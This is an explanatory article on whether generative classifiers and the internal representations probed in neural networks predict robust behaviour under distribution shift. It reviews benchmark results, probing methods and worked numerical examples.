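# Internal representations and reliable behaviour out of distribution

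## Generative and discriminative models, probes and distribution shift

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples, and its developers normally test the rule on more examples from the same source. In use, the data often come from elsewhere. A tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals may be used in a fourth, or a classifier of animal photographs may be given pictures from a camera in a new forest. Such a difference between training data and later data is called a *distribution shift*. Data from the training distribution are *in distribution*, and data from a different one are *out of distribution* (OOD). Accuracy often falls under a shift, sometimes steeply, and a good score on in-distribution test data gives little indication that it will.

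*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the established mathematical theories of generalisation mostly assume that new data resemble the training data, and that no guarantees exist for OOD data in the general case. Many researchers therefore look for evidence inside the model. A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its activations, and the pattern of activations for an input is the network's *representation* of that input. Suppose the representation of a photograph contains the position of the animal in it. Position is a *generating factor*, one of the variables in the process that produced the picture. Finding it in the representation does not by itself show that the network has learned something about how its data arise, or that a network that has learned this will keep working when the surface of the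 data changes. An old distinction between two kinds of classifier helps explain why.

### Two routes to a label

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y its label. A *discriminative* model learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. The other route is to learn p(x|y), the probability of the input given the label: what pictures of cows tend to look like, and what pictures of camels tend to look like. Bayes' rule converts the one into the other:

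p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the label is, and p(x) is the same for every label. A *generative classifier* therefore picks the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y).

For a long time most practitioners thought the second route was a detour. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised solving the classification problem directly rather than solving a more general problem first. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) tested this view by comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes, which is generative, separately estimates the probability of each feature given the label and multiplies the results, as though the features were independent within each class. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, fits one weight per feature so that the weighted sum predicts the label. Both produce a linear decision rule, which makes the comparison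 clean.

With unlimited data, logistic regression cannot do worse than naive Bayes, because it converges on the best linear rule, while naive Bayes converges on a linear rule that may not be the best. But naive Bayes can approach its own, higher, final error with far fewer examples. With n features, logistic regression needs on the order of n examples. Naive Bayes estimates its parameters by counting, and the number of examples needed to make all the counts accurate grows only as the logarithm of n. Ng and Jordan need further conditions to extend this result to the error rate, roughly that a good share of the features are relevant to the label. On 15 small public datasets, the results mostly matched the theory, with naive Bayes ahead at first and logistic regression catching up later. In a few cases, mainly the smallest datasets, there were too few examples for logistic regression to catch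 up. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) repeated the analysis for the loss that practitioners minimise in practice, and again found that logistic regression needs examples in proportion to n.

These results apply when training and test data come from the same distribution. Researchers have recently returned to generative classifiers, using deep networks instead of naive Bayes, because they hope these will be more robust than discriminative classifiers when the distribution changes.

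### Three meanings of "generative"

People use "generative" to describe a training objective, a way of using a model, or a representation. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these three meanings.

A model is generative by *objective* if it is trained to assign high probability to the data themselves, either p(x) or p(x|y). Language models usually meet this definition, because they are trained to increase the probability of a text, calculated as the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. A model is generative in *use* if someone classifies with it by comparing p(x|y) across labels. Most language models are not used this way. Given a question, they produce an answer from p(answer|question), which is discriminative prediction. Generative use would mean finding the candidate answer that makes the question most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025),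 in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, observe that sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning all currently use p(y|x).

A small experiment in the same study separates the effect of the training objective from the effect of how the model is used to classify. It used online comments labelled for toxicity and measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup the classifier handles worst. A standard discriminative network scored 35.7%. Li, Kumar and Pathak then put the label at the end of each comment and trained a network of the same design to predict the text as well as the label, which scored 35.4%. When they put the label first and classified by p(x|y), the probability of the text given the label, the score rose to 61.4%, though accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. The gain came from modelling the text given the label and then classifying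 with that model, since learning to model the text made no difference on its own.

In the remaining sense, a learned *representation* is generative if the generating factors can be recovered from it, and a purely discriminative model may have one. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves this for an idealised setting. Each class c has a centre v_c on a sphere. An example's generating factors z are a point on the same sphere, drawn with density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), so a larger κ means a tighter cluster around the centre. A function g turns z into the picture x, and no two settings of the factors give the same picture. An encoder f with a linear classifier on top is trained to predict the class using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If training reaches the global minimum, and the classes are numerous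 and well spread out, then f(g(z)) is a linear function of z. The network has inverted the process that made the pictures, even though it was trained only to predict labels.

The theorem's conditions are strong, and they do not separate factors that define a class from factors that only accompany it. If cows usually stand on grass, grass helps determine where the cow cluster lies. The network recovers both shape and background, and the theorem does not establish whether the classifier on top weights them sensibly.

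### A cow on sand

A simple example illustrates the weighting problem. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by classifying the background, but it then fails on cows on a beach. The animal's shape is the *core feature* in this example, because it is related to the label through the label's meaning. Background is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label only in the training data, and a rule that relies on it is a *shortcut*.

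Put numbers on this. Cows and camels are equally common, shape matches the label in 90% of the pictures and background in 95%, and the two kinds of mismatch occur independently. A picture arrives with a cow's shape on sand. Naive Bayes multiplies the evidence:

odds of cow to camel = (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 9 × 1/19 ≈ 0.47

The output is "camel", with a probability of about 68%. If shape matches the label 98% of the time, the odds favour "cow" by 49/19, or about 2.6, so the output is "cow". The output changes at 95%, where shape is as reliable as background.

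This classifier has modelled both features correctly. About two thirds of the training pictures that show a cow's shape on sand really are of camels. A discriminative model would not help, because naive Bayes and logistic regression produce identical classifiers when the independence assumption holds and data are unlimited, as lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison explain. Where the assumption fails, naive Bayes can do worse. For example, if it treats "sand" and "beige" as two features although they always occur together, it counts the background evidence twice. The odds of a cow at 98% shape reliability then become 49/361, and the answer flips back to "camel". Logistic regression can share one weight between the duplicates.

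So modelling everything in the picture helps when the core feature is also the more consistent one, but it does not by itself ensure the right answer. Li, Kumar and Pathak found the same dependence in simulated data, where a generative classifier lost its advantage both in and out of distribution once they made the core feature noisy enough.

The shortcut lowers accuracy only when the backgrounds change. With shape at 90%, the classifier's answer always follows the background, so it is right 95% of the time on data like the training data, 50% of the time when backgrounds are evenly split, and never on cows on sand. These proportions are realistic. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes Waterbirds, a standard benchmark made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, while the test images are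 split evenly.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious, intuitively, when one does not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. That cannot be settled by how strong the correlation is, and they have a compact illustration. Let a cause X₁ produce Y, and let Y in turn produce an effect X₂:

X₁ = noise of variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

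The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ²+1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ²+1). When σ² is 10, the weights are 0.09 for X₁, the cause of Y, and 0.91 for X₂, its effect. Because the effect is the better predictor, any method that minimises training error will rely heavily on it. If an intervention then sets X₂ to a million, the prediction is off by roughly 900,000. Predicting from X₁ alone, with a weight of 1, is less accurate on the training data, but the intervention does not change its accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues propose finding such stable rules by comparing several training environments. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, the difference is a sign that grass does not determine whether an animal is a cow.

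### Kinds of shift

A claim that a model is "robust to shift" means little unless we know which shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treats all data as a mixture of domains. Each domain d, such as a hospital, a camera or a demographic group, has its own distribution P_d. The training distribution is a weighted sum, Σ q_d P_d, and a shift is a change in the weights q_d.

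In a *subpopulation shift*, every test domain occurs in training, but the proportions differ. For example, cows on sand make up 5% of the cows in training and half of them in the test. Because a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on one group, researchers usually report the worst-group accuracy. In a *domain shift*, which Koh and colleagues call domain generalisation, the test domains do not occur in training, as when a model is tested on slides from a new hospital or on cows in snow. Researchers then usually report the average error over the new domains.

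Under a subpopulation shift, the training data contain evidence against the shortcut, if only in a few examples, and giving those examples more weight may be enough. Under a domain shift, the training data may contain no such examples. One WILDS dataset combines both kinds of shift. Models classify land use in satellite images, training on earlier years and being tested on later ones, and are also scored separately for each region. In one comparison, a model scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues add that no model can be expected to withstand arbitrary shifts, and that robustness to one kind of shift often doesn't carry over to another.

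### Linear probes and control tasks

The usual instrument for finding out what a representation contains is the *linear probe*. Suppose researchers have several thousand pictures and know the true horizontal position z of the object in each. They run the pictures through the network with its weights frozen, so that nothing in the network changes, and record the activations h. Then they fit a linear formula

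ẑ = w · h + b

choosing w and b to make the squared errors small, and apply it to pictures they had kept back. If the formula predicts position well on those, position is *decodable* from the representation.

For a quantity such as position the score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of (z − ẑ)²) / (sum of (z − mean of z)²)

A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For a yes-or-no variable, the probe is typically a logistic regression, and researchers report its accuracy or its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

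Reizinger and colleagues tested their theorem in simulations. With five generating factors and 100 classes, a linear map recovered the factors with an R² of 0.998. The figure fell to 0.821 with twenty factors, and to 0.655 with five factors but very tight clusters, so recovery is not guaranteed even in data built to fit the theory. They also probed the raw input, a comparison that every probe result needs. On dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes, a linear decoder's estimate of horizontal position correlated 0.92 with the truth when read from the raw pixels and 0.99 when read from a trained network, so the network added little. On another set, the correlation for an object's angle rose from 0.04 with the raw input to 0.93 with the network, which clearly added something there. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build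 this comparison into their definitions. They define a *world model* as an image of the world's state that a simple function can read from the network's internal activity, and call it *learned* only if no comparably simple function can read it from the input.

Another worry is that the probe, itself a trained model, may have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. Its probes predict parts of speech (45 tags, such as noun and verb) from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. The *control task* assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy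 on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2 to 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4), and Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer simply makes it easier to identify the word.

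*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is an odd stand-in for language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This is a fair objection to what the subtraction measures, but some baseline is still needed, as the paper agrees. Researchers now tend to design the control around the particular confound they are concerned about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written-out reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position,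 and the real probes still outperformed it by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUC in two models.

### From decodable to reliable

For some purposes decodability is all that anyone needs. If the worry is that a speech model stores who is speaking, a probe settles it: *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports one that identified speakers with 94.5% balanced accuracy. A prediction about behaviour under shift needs much more. The inference from a successful probe to a reliable model passes through four claims:

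1. The factor is decodable from the representation.
2. The factor organises the representation, meaning that it accounts for most of the variation in the activations.
3. The model causally uses the factor, so that changing its internal value changes the output accordingly.
4. That use persists under shift, and still governs the output on data unlike the training data.

A factor can be decodable from a representation without organising it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) test for organisation by predicting the activations from the factors. The resulting *reverse* R² is the share of the activations' variance that the factors explain linearly. They trained two networks of the same design to recover two factors, penalising large weights in only one network. Ordinary probing gave an R² of 1.000 for both, but the reverse R² was 0.99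 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. Even a wide network with random, untrained weights can pass the ordinary test. Both trained networks did equally well on OOD data in this simulation, so the bearing of organisation on reliability has to be shown case by case. A probe may also succeed because the factor is correlated with something else the representation encodes. For example, *Beyond Decodability* notes that a representation that identifies a word will let a probe predict the word's grammatical category.

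A network may organise information in its internal state without using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe how this could happen in a network whose internal state has two parts, with the world model in one and the output depending only on the other. The unused part could still hold most of the variance. Real networks show at least a weaker gap, between what can be decoded and what is used. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that stand for the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes found little there. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a model ignores a factor. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where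 a language model had answered wrongly. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

Evidence that a model uses a factor has to come from intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers erase the factor and see whether performance suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the method's main finding, that how well a probe decodes a property need not track how much the property matters to the task. Researchers can also set the factor to a new value, or copy in its value from another input, as in interchange interventions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a network, trained on Amazon reviews to predict the next character, in which one neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive.

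Such an experiment establishes use only on the inputs tested. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow that a world model may be only *local*, operating for some states of the world and not for others, and suspect that this is the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A factor may also be used on every input but carry too little weight. In the cow example with shape at 90%, changing only the shape in a picture of a camel on sand to a cow's raises the probability of "cow" from 0.6% to 32%. Shape has a causal effect on the output both on the beach and in the pasture, but the classifier still labels every cow on the beach a camel.

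## Classifiers built from generative models

A classifier that models both the cow and the sand can still label the cow a camel if the sand predicted the label better than the animal did in training. This can now be tested on real data, because modern image and text generators can estimate p(x|y) for whole photographs and paragraphs. Li, Kumar and Pathak ran such a test, reasoning that a network can predict the label from the background alone but has to model the animal in order to model the whole picture.

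### How a generator assigns a label

A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise. To train one, developers take an image x, mix in random noise ε, and ask the network to predict the noise. A time step t sets the strength of the mixture:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

When ᾱ_t is close to 1 the picture is almost clean, and when it is close to 0 almost nothing but noise remains. The network also receives the label y, so it can learn what noisy pictures of each class look like. Classifying a new photograph then takes five steps:

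1. Draw some noise and a time step, and mix the noise into the photograph.
2. Let the network predict the noise once under each label, such as "waterbird" and "landbird".
3. Compute the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.
4. Repeat with many draws and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

A diffusion model does not give an exact likelihood in one pass, but its average error, with the sign reversed, approximates a lower bound on log p(x|y), up to a constant and a reweighting of the time steps. Intuitively, the correct label helps the network fill in what the noise has hidden. For tasks with two labels, Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 draws of noise under each label, or 200 passes through the network per picture, where an ordinary classifier needs one. They say the procedure currently takes too much computation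 to be practical.

Text is simpler. An *autoregressive* language model, which predicts a text token by token, usually begins from a marker for the start of the text. Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced that marker with a token for the label. To classify a comment, they ran the model once per label and compared the sums

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y)

Suppose a comment has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.05 after the "toxic" label and 0.01, 0.20 and 0.02 after the "not toxic" label. The products are 0.0001 for "toxic" and 0.00004 for "not toxic". If the labels are equally common, the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of "toxic", a probability of about 71%. Every token affects the result, including those that have nothing to do with toxicity.

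### Five benchmarks

Li, Kumar and Pathak compared these classifiers with discriminative ones on five standard benchmarks. Waterbirds, the satellite images (FMoW) and the online comments (CivilComments) were introduced earlier. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell whether someone has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because few of the men are blond. Camelyon contains microscope slides of tissue, with training data from three hospitals and test data from a fourth.

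Four discriminative methods served as baselines. Standard training minimises the average label loss. Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and uses it to pick out the examples a second network should focus on. Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the examples with high loss, and trains again with extra copies of them. The fourth baseline samples equally from each class, which is equivalent to last-layer retraining when the shortcut hasn't been annotated. No method used information about the shortcut, and Li, Kumar and Pathak chose all settings by in-distribution accuracy.

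| Accuracy (%) | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Class balancing | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, in distribution | 88.8 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2 | 28.9 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA, in distribution | 92.4 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5 | 34.0 | 42.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
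| Camelyon, in distribution | 95.2 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| Camelyon, OOD | 78.3 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW, in distribution | 51.1 | 49.6 | 52.1 | 39.3 | 62.8 |
| FMoW, OOD worst group | 27.5 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments, in distribution | 90.6 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 79.8 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier has the best score under shift on every benchmark. Its lead over the best baseline is 46.5 points on Waterbirds and 12.5 on Camelyon, but only 4.0 on FMoW, 3.3 on CivilComments and 0.5 on CelebA. On CivilComments, it also loses 10.8 points of ordinary accuracy compared with standard training, a large loss for a gain of 8.1 points in the worst group.

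The choice of baseline also matters a lot on CivilComments. In the earlier comparison, where both classifiers had the same network design, the discriminative one scored 35.7% in the worst group. The discriminative network in the table, which reads text in both directions, scored 53.3%. Changing the discriminative network and its training settings therefore raised the score by 17.6 points, about twice the generative classifier's lead over the better discriminative network.

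A model can score higher out of distribution (OOD) simply because it is a better classifier overall. To check for this, researchers plot OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for many training runs. Discriminative models tend to fall along a line, and a model above that line has *effective robustness*, meaning that it does better out of distribution than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that generative classifiers had effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results were noisy. They did not find it on Waterbirds or FMoW, where the generative classifier was more accurate on both kinds of data but stayed on the same line. The most striking number in the table is therefore not evidence of effective robustness. Generative classifiers also showed effective robustness on two further benchmarks, one with 17 classes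 of animals and one with 30 broader classes, and the effect was stronger on the second.

### When the label loss stops teaching

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to what happens during training. For the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. When the network classifies an example correctly with 99% confidence, the derivative has magnitude 0.01, a fiftieth of its magnitude at 50%. Once the background is enough to classify most pictures confidently, the network learns very little about birds from those pictures. Only the few exceptions still produce a large loss, and the network can memorise them individually. A generative model never runs out of things to learn in this way, because there is always more of the picture to predict.

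They checked this on CivilComments by measuring the size of each example's gradient during training, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative network, the majority group's gradient soon vanished, while the minority group's gradient started high and then decayed. In the generative classifier, the two groups had similar gradients, which rose slightly over training. This fits the explanation, but it does not show what the generative classifier learned from those gradients. They can persist because the likelihood of an individual text can always rise further, even if the classifier is learning details unrelated to toxicity.

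The experiment with the label at the end of the comment ruled out, for this dataset, the explanation that learning to predict text improves a classifier's features in general. Model size does not seem to explain the results either. The image generator has 395 million parameters, while a ResNet-50, the smallest of the convolutional baselines, has 26 million, but larger ResNets did not do better on Waterbirds or Camelyon. On CivilComments, the generative model was the smaller of the two. Making the generative classifier larger did not reliably help either. On Camelyon, a smaller version did better out of distribution than one 5.5 times as large.

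Pretraining is harder to rule out. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all the classifiers from scratch, but the diffusion model works on images compressed by a network that had been trained on other data. When they replaced this network with a simple linear compression fitted separately to each dataset, OOD accuracy on Camelyon rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and CelebA improved too. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that the pretrained part has no consistent effect across the datasets, which is fair, but on Waterbirds it accounts for more than a third of the gain over standard training. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which gave the discriminative side an advantage. This helped on CelebA but did not match the generative classifier's effective robustness.

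Only the text experiment compares the two objectives using the same architecture. In the image experiments, the generator is a U-Net, a network whose output is the same size as its input, while the baselines are ResNets.

### Which kind of classifier wins on which data

To find out when the advantage should appear, Li, Kumar and Pathak turned to artificial data. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

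x_core = y + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

x_spu = yB with probability 0.9, and −yB otherwise

x_noise = 1,024 values of pure noise

B sets the size of the shortcut. When σ is 0.15, the core feature alone classifies the data almost perfectly. The discriminative method is logistic regression, and the generative method is *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class, using the same covariance matrix Σ for both. The LDA weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), so a feature gets more weight when the class averages μ₊ and μ₋ are far apart relative to the spread within each class.

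LDA and logistic regression had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA did much better on the minority of examples in which the shortcut misleads. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until there were thousands. With so many noise features and so few examples, logistic regression could fit the training data in many ways, and it used both the noise and the shortcut.

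When Li, Kumar and Pathak raised σ to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did worse both in and out of distribution. A calculation for unlimited data shows why. With σ at 0.15, the core feature's weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut has class averages of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B² within each class, so it raises or lowers the score by about 4.4, whatever the value of B. This is far less than the core feature's typical contribution of 89. With σ at 0.6, the core feature typically contributes only about 5.6. When the two features disagree, LDA is then right only if x_core is more than 0.8 on the correct side of zero, which happens about 63% of the time.

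LDA gives the shortcut too much weight here because it assumes that a feature with only two possible values follows a bell curve. A cue that is right 90% of the time should contribute ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds. Logistic regression does not assume bell curves, so with enough data it would find that value and get 84% of the conflicting cases right. A generative classifier can therefore fail either because the core feature is unreliable or because its model of the data has the wrong form.

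Li, Kumar and Pathak also varied the size of the shortcut and the strength of the noise, and mapped which method won with 32 training examples. LDA won both in and out of distribution when the noise was strong, and logistic regression won both when it was weak. In a region between these, logistic regression was better in distribution and LDA was better out of distribution. Waterbirds and FMoW behave like the strong-noise region, CelebA and CivilComments behave like the one in between, and Camelyon is on the border of the two. But nobody knows how to measure the size of a shortcut in real photographs on this scale, so researchers can't yet use the map to predict which method will win on a dataset. They can place a dataset on the map only after running both kinds of classifier on it.

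### Text without a shortcut

In a larger comparison of text classifiers, *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found no general advantage for either generative or discriminative models. They trained transformers from scratch on nine datasets, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech. Across 2,835 experiments, they varied the amount of data from 128 examples to the full set and used networks of 1, 6 and 12 layers. The discriminative classifier was a bidirectional encoder. The generative ones included an autoregressive model with the label first, as in Li, Kumar and Pathak, and a text diffusion model, which learns to restore masked words.

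With one layer, only the encoder kept improving as the data grew. With twelve layers, the autoregressive and diffusion models were ahead when data were scarce, and their lead shrank with more data, much as Ng and Jordan had found for simple linear classifiers. With the full data, the best large model was trained to fill in masked words and then used to fill in the label, a method between the generative and discriminative approaches.

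Kasa and colleagues also corrupted the test texts, by deleting random tokens or replacing them with others, and recorded how much corruption it took to lower a model's score by 10%. These are the results for twelve layers:

| Classifier | Tokens deleted | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

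The autoregressive classifier was less robust than the encoder, the reverse of what Li, Kumar and Pathak found on CivilComments. The results are compatible because the CivilComments test changes a correlation, whereas this one changes the words themselves. A classifier that adds up the log-probability of every token includes the damaged ones, and random words can shift the total more under one label than under another. The diffusion model was the most robust, but it had been trained to restore damaged text, which resembles the test, so its robustness may have little to do with being generative.

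### Pretrained generators and object shape

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three large text-to-image models into classifiers without further training. They used two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and one autoregressive model, Parti. They represented each class with a sentence such as "A bad photo of a dog", and the model's answer was the class whose sentence made the picture most probable.

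The tests used a collection of 17 datasets of distorted or unusual images, which 90 people had also classified. One dataset contains images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. *Shape bias* is the share of decisions that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. People score 96% on average. Most discriminative image models score far lower, because they tend to follow the texture.

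| Model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

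Error consistency measures whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same images, after correcting for chance. Imagen had the highest value of any model tested at the time. But the table gives little reason to treat shape bias as a measure of reliability. Parti follows shape almost as often as people do but is barely more accurate on these images than an ordinary ResNet-50. Shape bias also excludes wrong answers that match neither cue. If a model follows the shape on 20 of 100 pictures and the texture on 5, and is wrong about the other 75, its shape bias is 80%. All three generators were also much worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

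Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise used to train diffusion models hides fine texture but leaves the outlines. To test this, they added the same kind of noise to the training images of a ResNet-50, keeping its objective purely discriminative. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they added noise to the test images as well, its shape bias reached 78%, but its OOD accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.43. Much of the apparent effect of the generative objective can therefore come from noise.

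An even simpler explanation is that Jaini and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels for Imagen, which removed fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) shrank the pictures in the same way for an open version of CLIP, a discriminative model that matches pictures with captions. Its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring the pictures instead raised its shape bias to 96% and gave an error consistency of 0.37, higher than Imagen's 0.31, but its OOD accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.72. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred pictures without retraining.

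Wolff and colleagues conclude that the low resolution alone is enough to explain Imagen's similarity to human vision. This is convincing for Imagen, but Stable Diffusion received its pictures at 512 × 512 and Parti at 256 × 256, so shrinking cannot explain their shape bias. Diffusion noise cannot explain Parti's shape bias either, because Parti is not a diffusion model. Pretraining data may explain it. The generators all learned from very large collections of captioned images, but the collections and the language encoders differed between models, and Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that these differences prevent them from attributing the results to any single factor.

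### One network with two objectives

The obvious remedy is to vary the objective and keep everything else fixed. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did so with *joint energy-based models*, which get both kinds of probability from one network. The network computes a score f_y(x) for each label, as any classifier does, and

p(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x)

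p(x) = Σ_k exp f_k(x) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible inputs sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every score leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so an ordinary classifier makes no use of their overall level. A joint energy-based model uses that level to represent how probable the picture is. A number α sets the balance in training, from 0 for the label alone to 1 for the picture alone.

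Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven such models across the range and compared them with people on six kinds of task, including judgements of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and the image regions people consider informative. The most human-like model always had an α between 0.3 and 0.8. Shape bias rose steadily with α and came close to 70% in the best mixed models, well above a ResNet-50's. They left out the shape score at α = 1 because a model trained only on p(x) has never learned the categories. These comparisons are better evidence that the objective itself matters, since the architecture and data stay the same.

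The combined objective is also less of a compromise than the paper's title suggests. Its two terms, log p(y|x) and log p(x), add up to log p(x, y), which also equals log p(x|y) + log p(y). Equal weights therefore give the objective of a generative classifier, apart from a rescaling that keeps the two terms comparable in size. The best results tend to come from weights close to these, which make the method similar to the one Li, Kumar and Pathak used. The "purely generative" end of the scale is a model that ignores labels.

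The study seems to conflict with their finding that adding p(x) to a text classifier changed nothing. One possible reason is that the text model predicted words and labels through separate outputs, so it could learn each task without changing how it did the other. A joint energy-based model uses the same scores to model the inputs and predict the labels. The experiments also measured different outcomes, worst-group accuracy in one and resemblance to people in the other. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like model can reproduce human errors, and that their measure does not guarantee robustness.

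### From the objective to the representation

It is tempting to conclude that a generative classifier does better under shift because it represents how its data arise. The accuracy figures do not establish this. Li, Kumar and Pathak themselves describe a construction that shows why. Take a generative classifier p(x|y) and mix it with any other distribution over images, using the same mixture for every label:

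p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

The added term is the same under every label, so when the labels are equally common, it changes neither their ranking nor the accuracy. But as λ approaches zero, almost everything the model generates comes from p_other, which may be random noise. Two models can therefore classify identically while modelling very different distributions. In their experiments too, a diffusion model reached 90% accuracy on CelebA although the faces it generated had obvious flaws.

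Generated samples can suggest what a classifier has learned. As training on CelebA progressed, the picture generated from one fixed noise pattern under the "blond" label turned into a blond man, a sign that the model was coming to link hair colour and gender less closely. But generating a feature is not enough to show that the classifier uses it, although Li, Kumar and Pathak consider it enough. A feature that the model generates equally often under both labels cancels out when the model compares them, so it may be present in every sample and have no effect on any answer.

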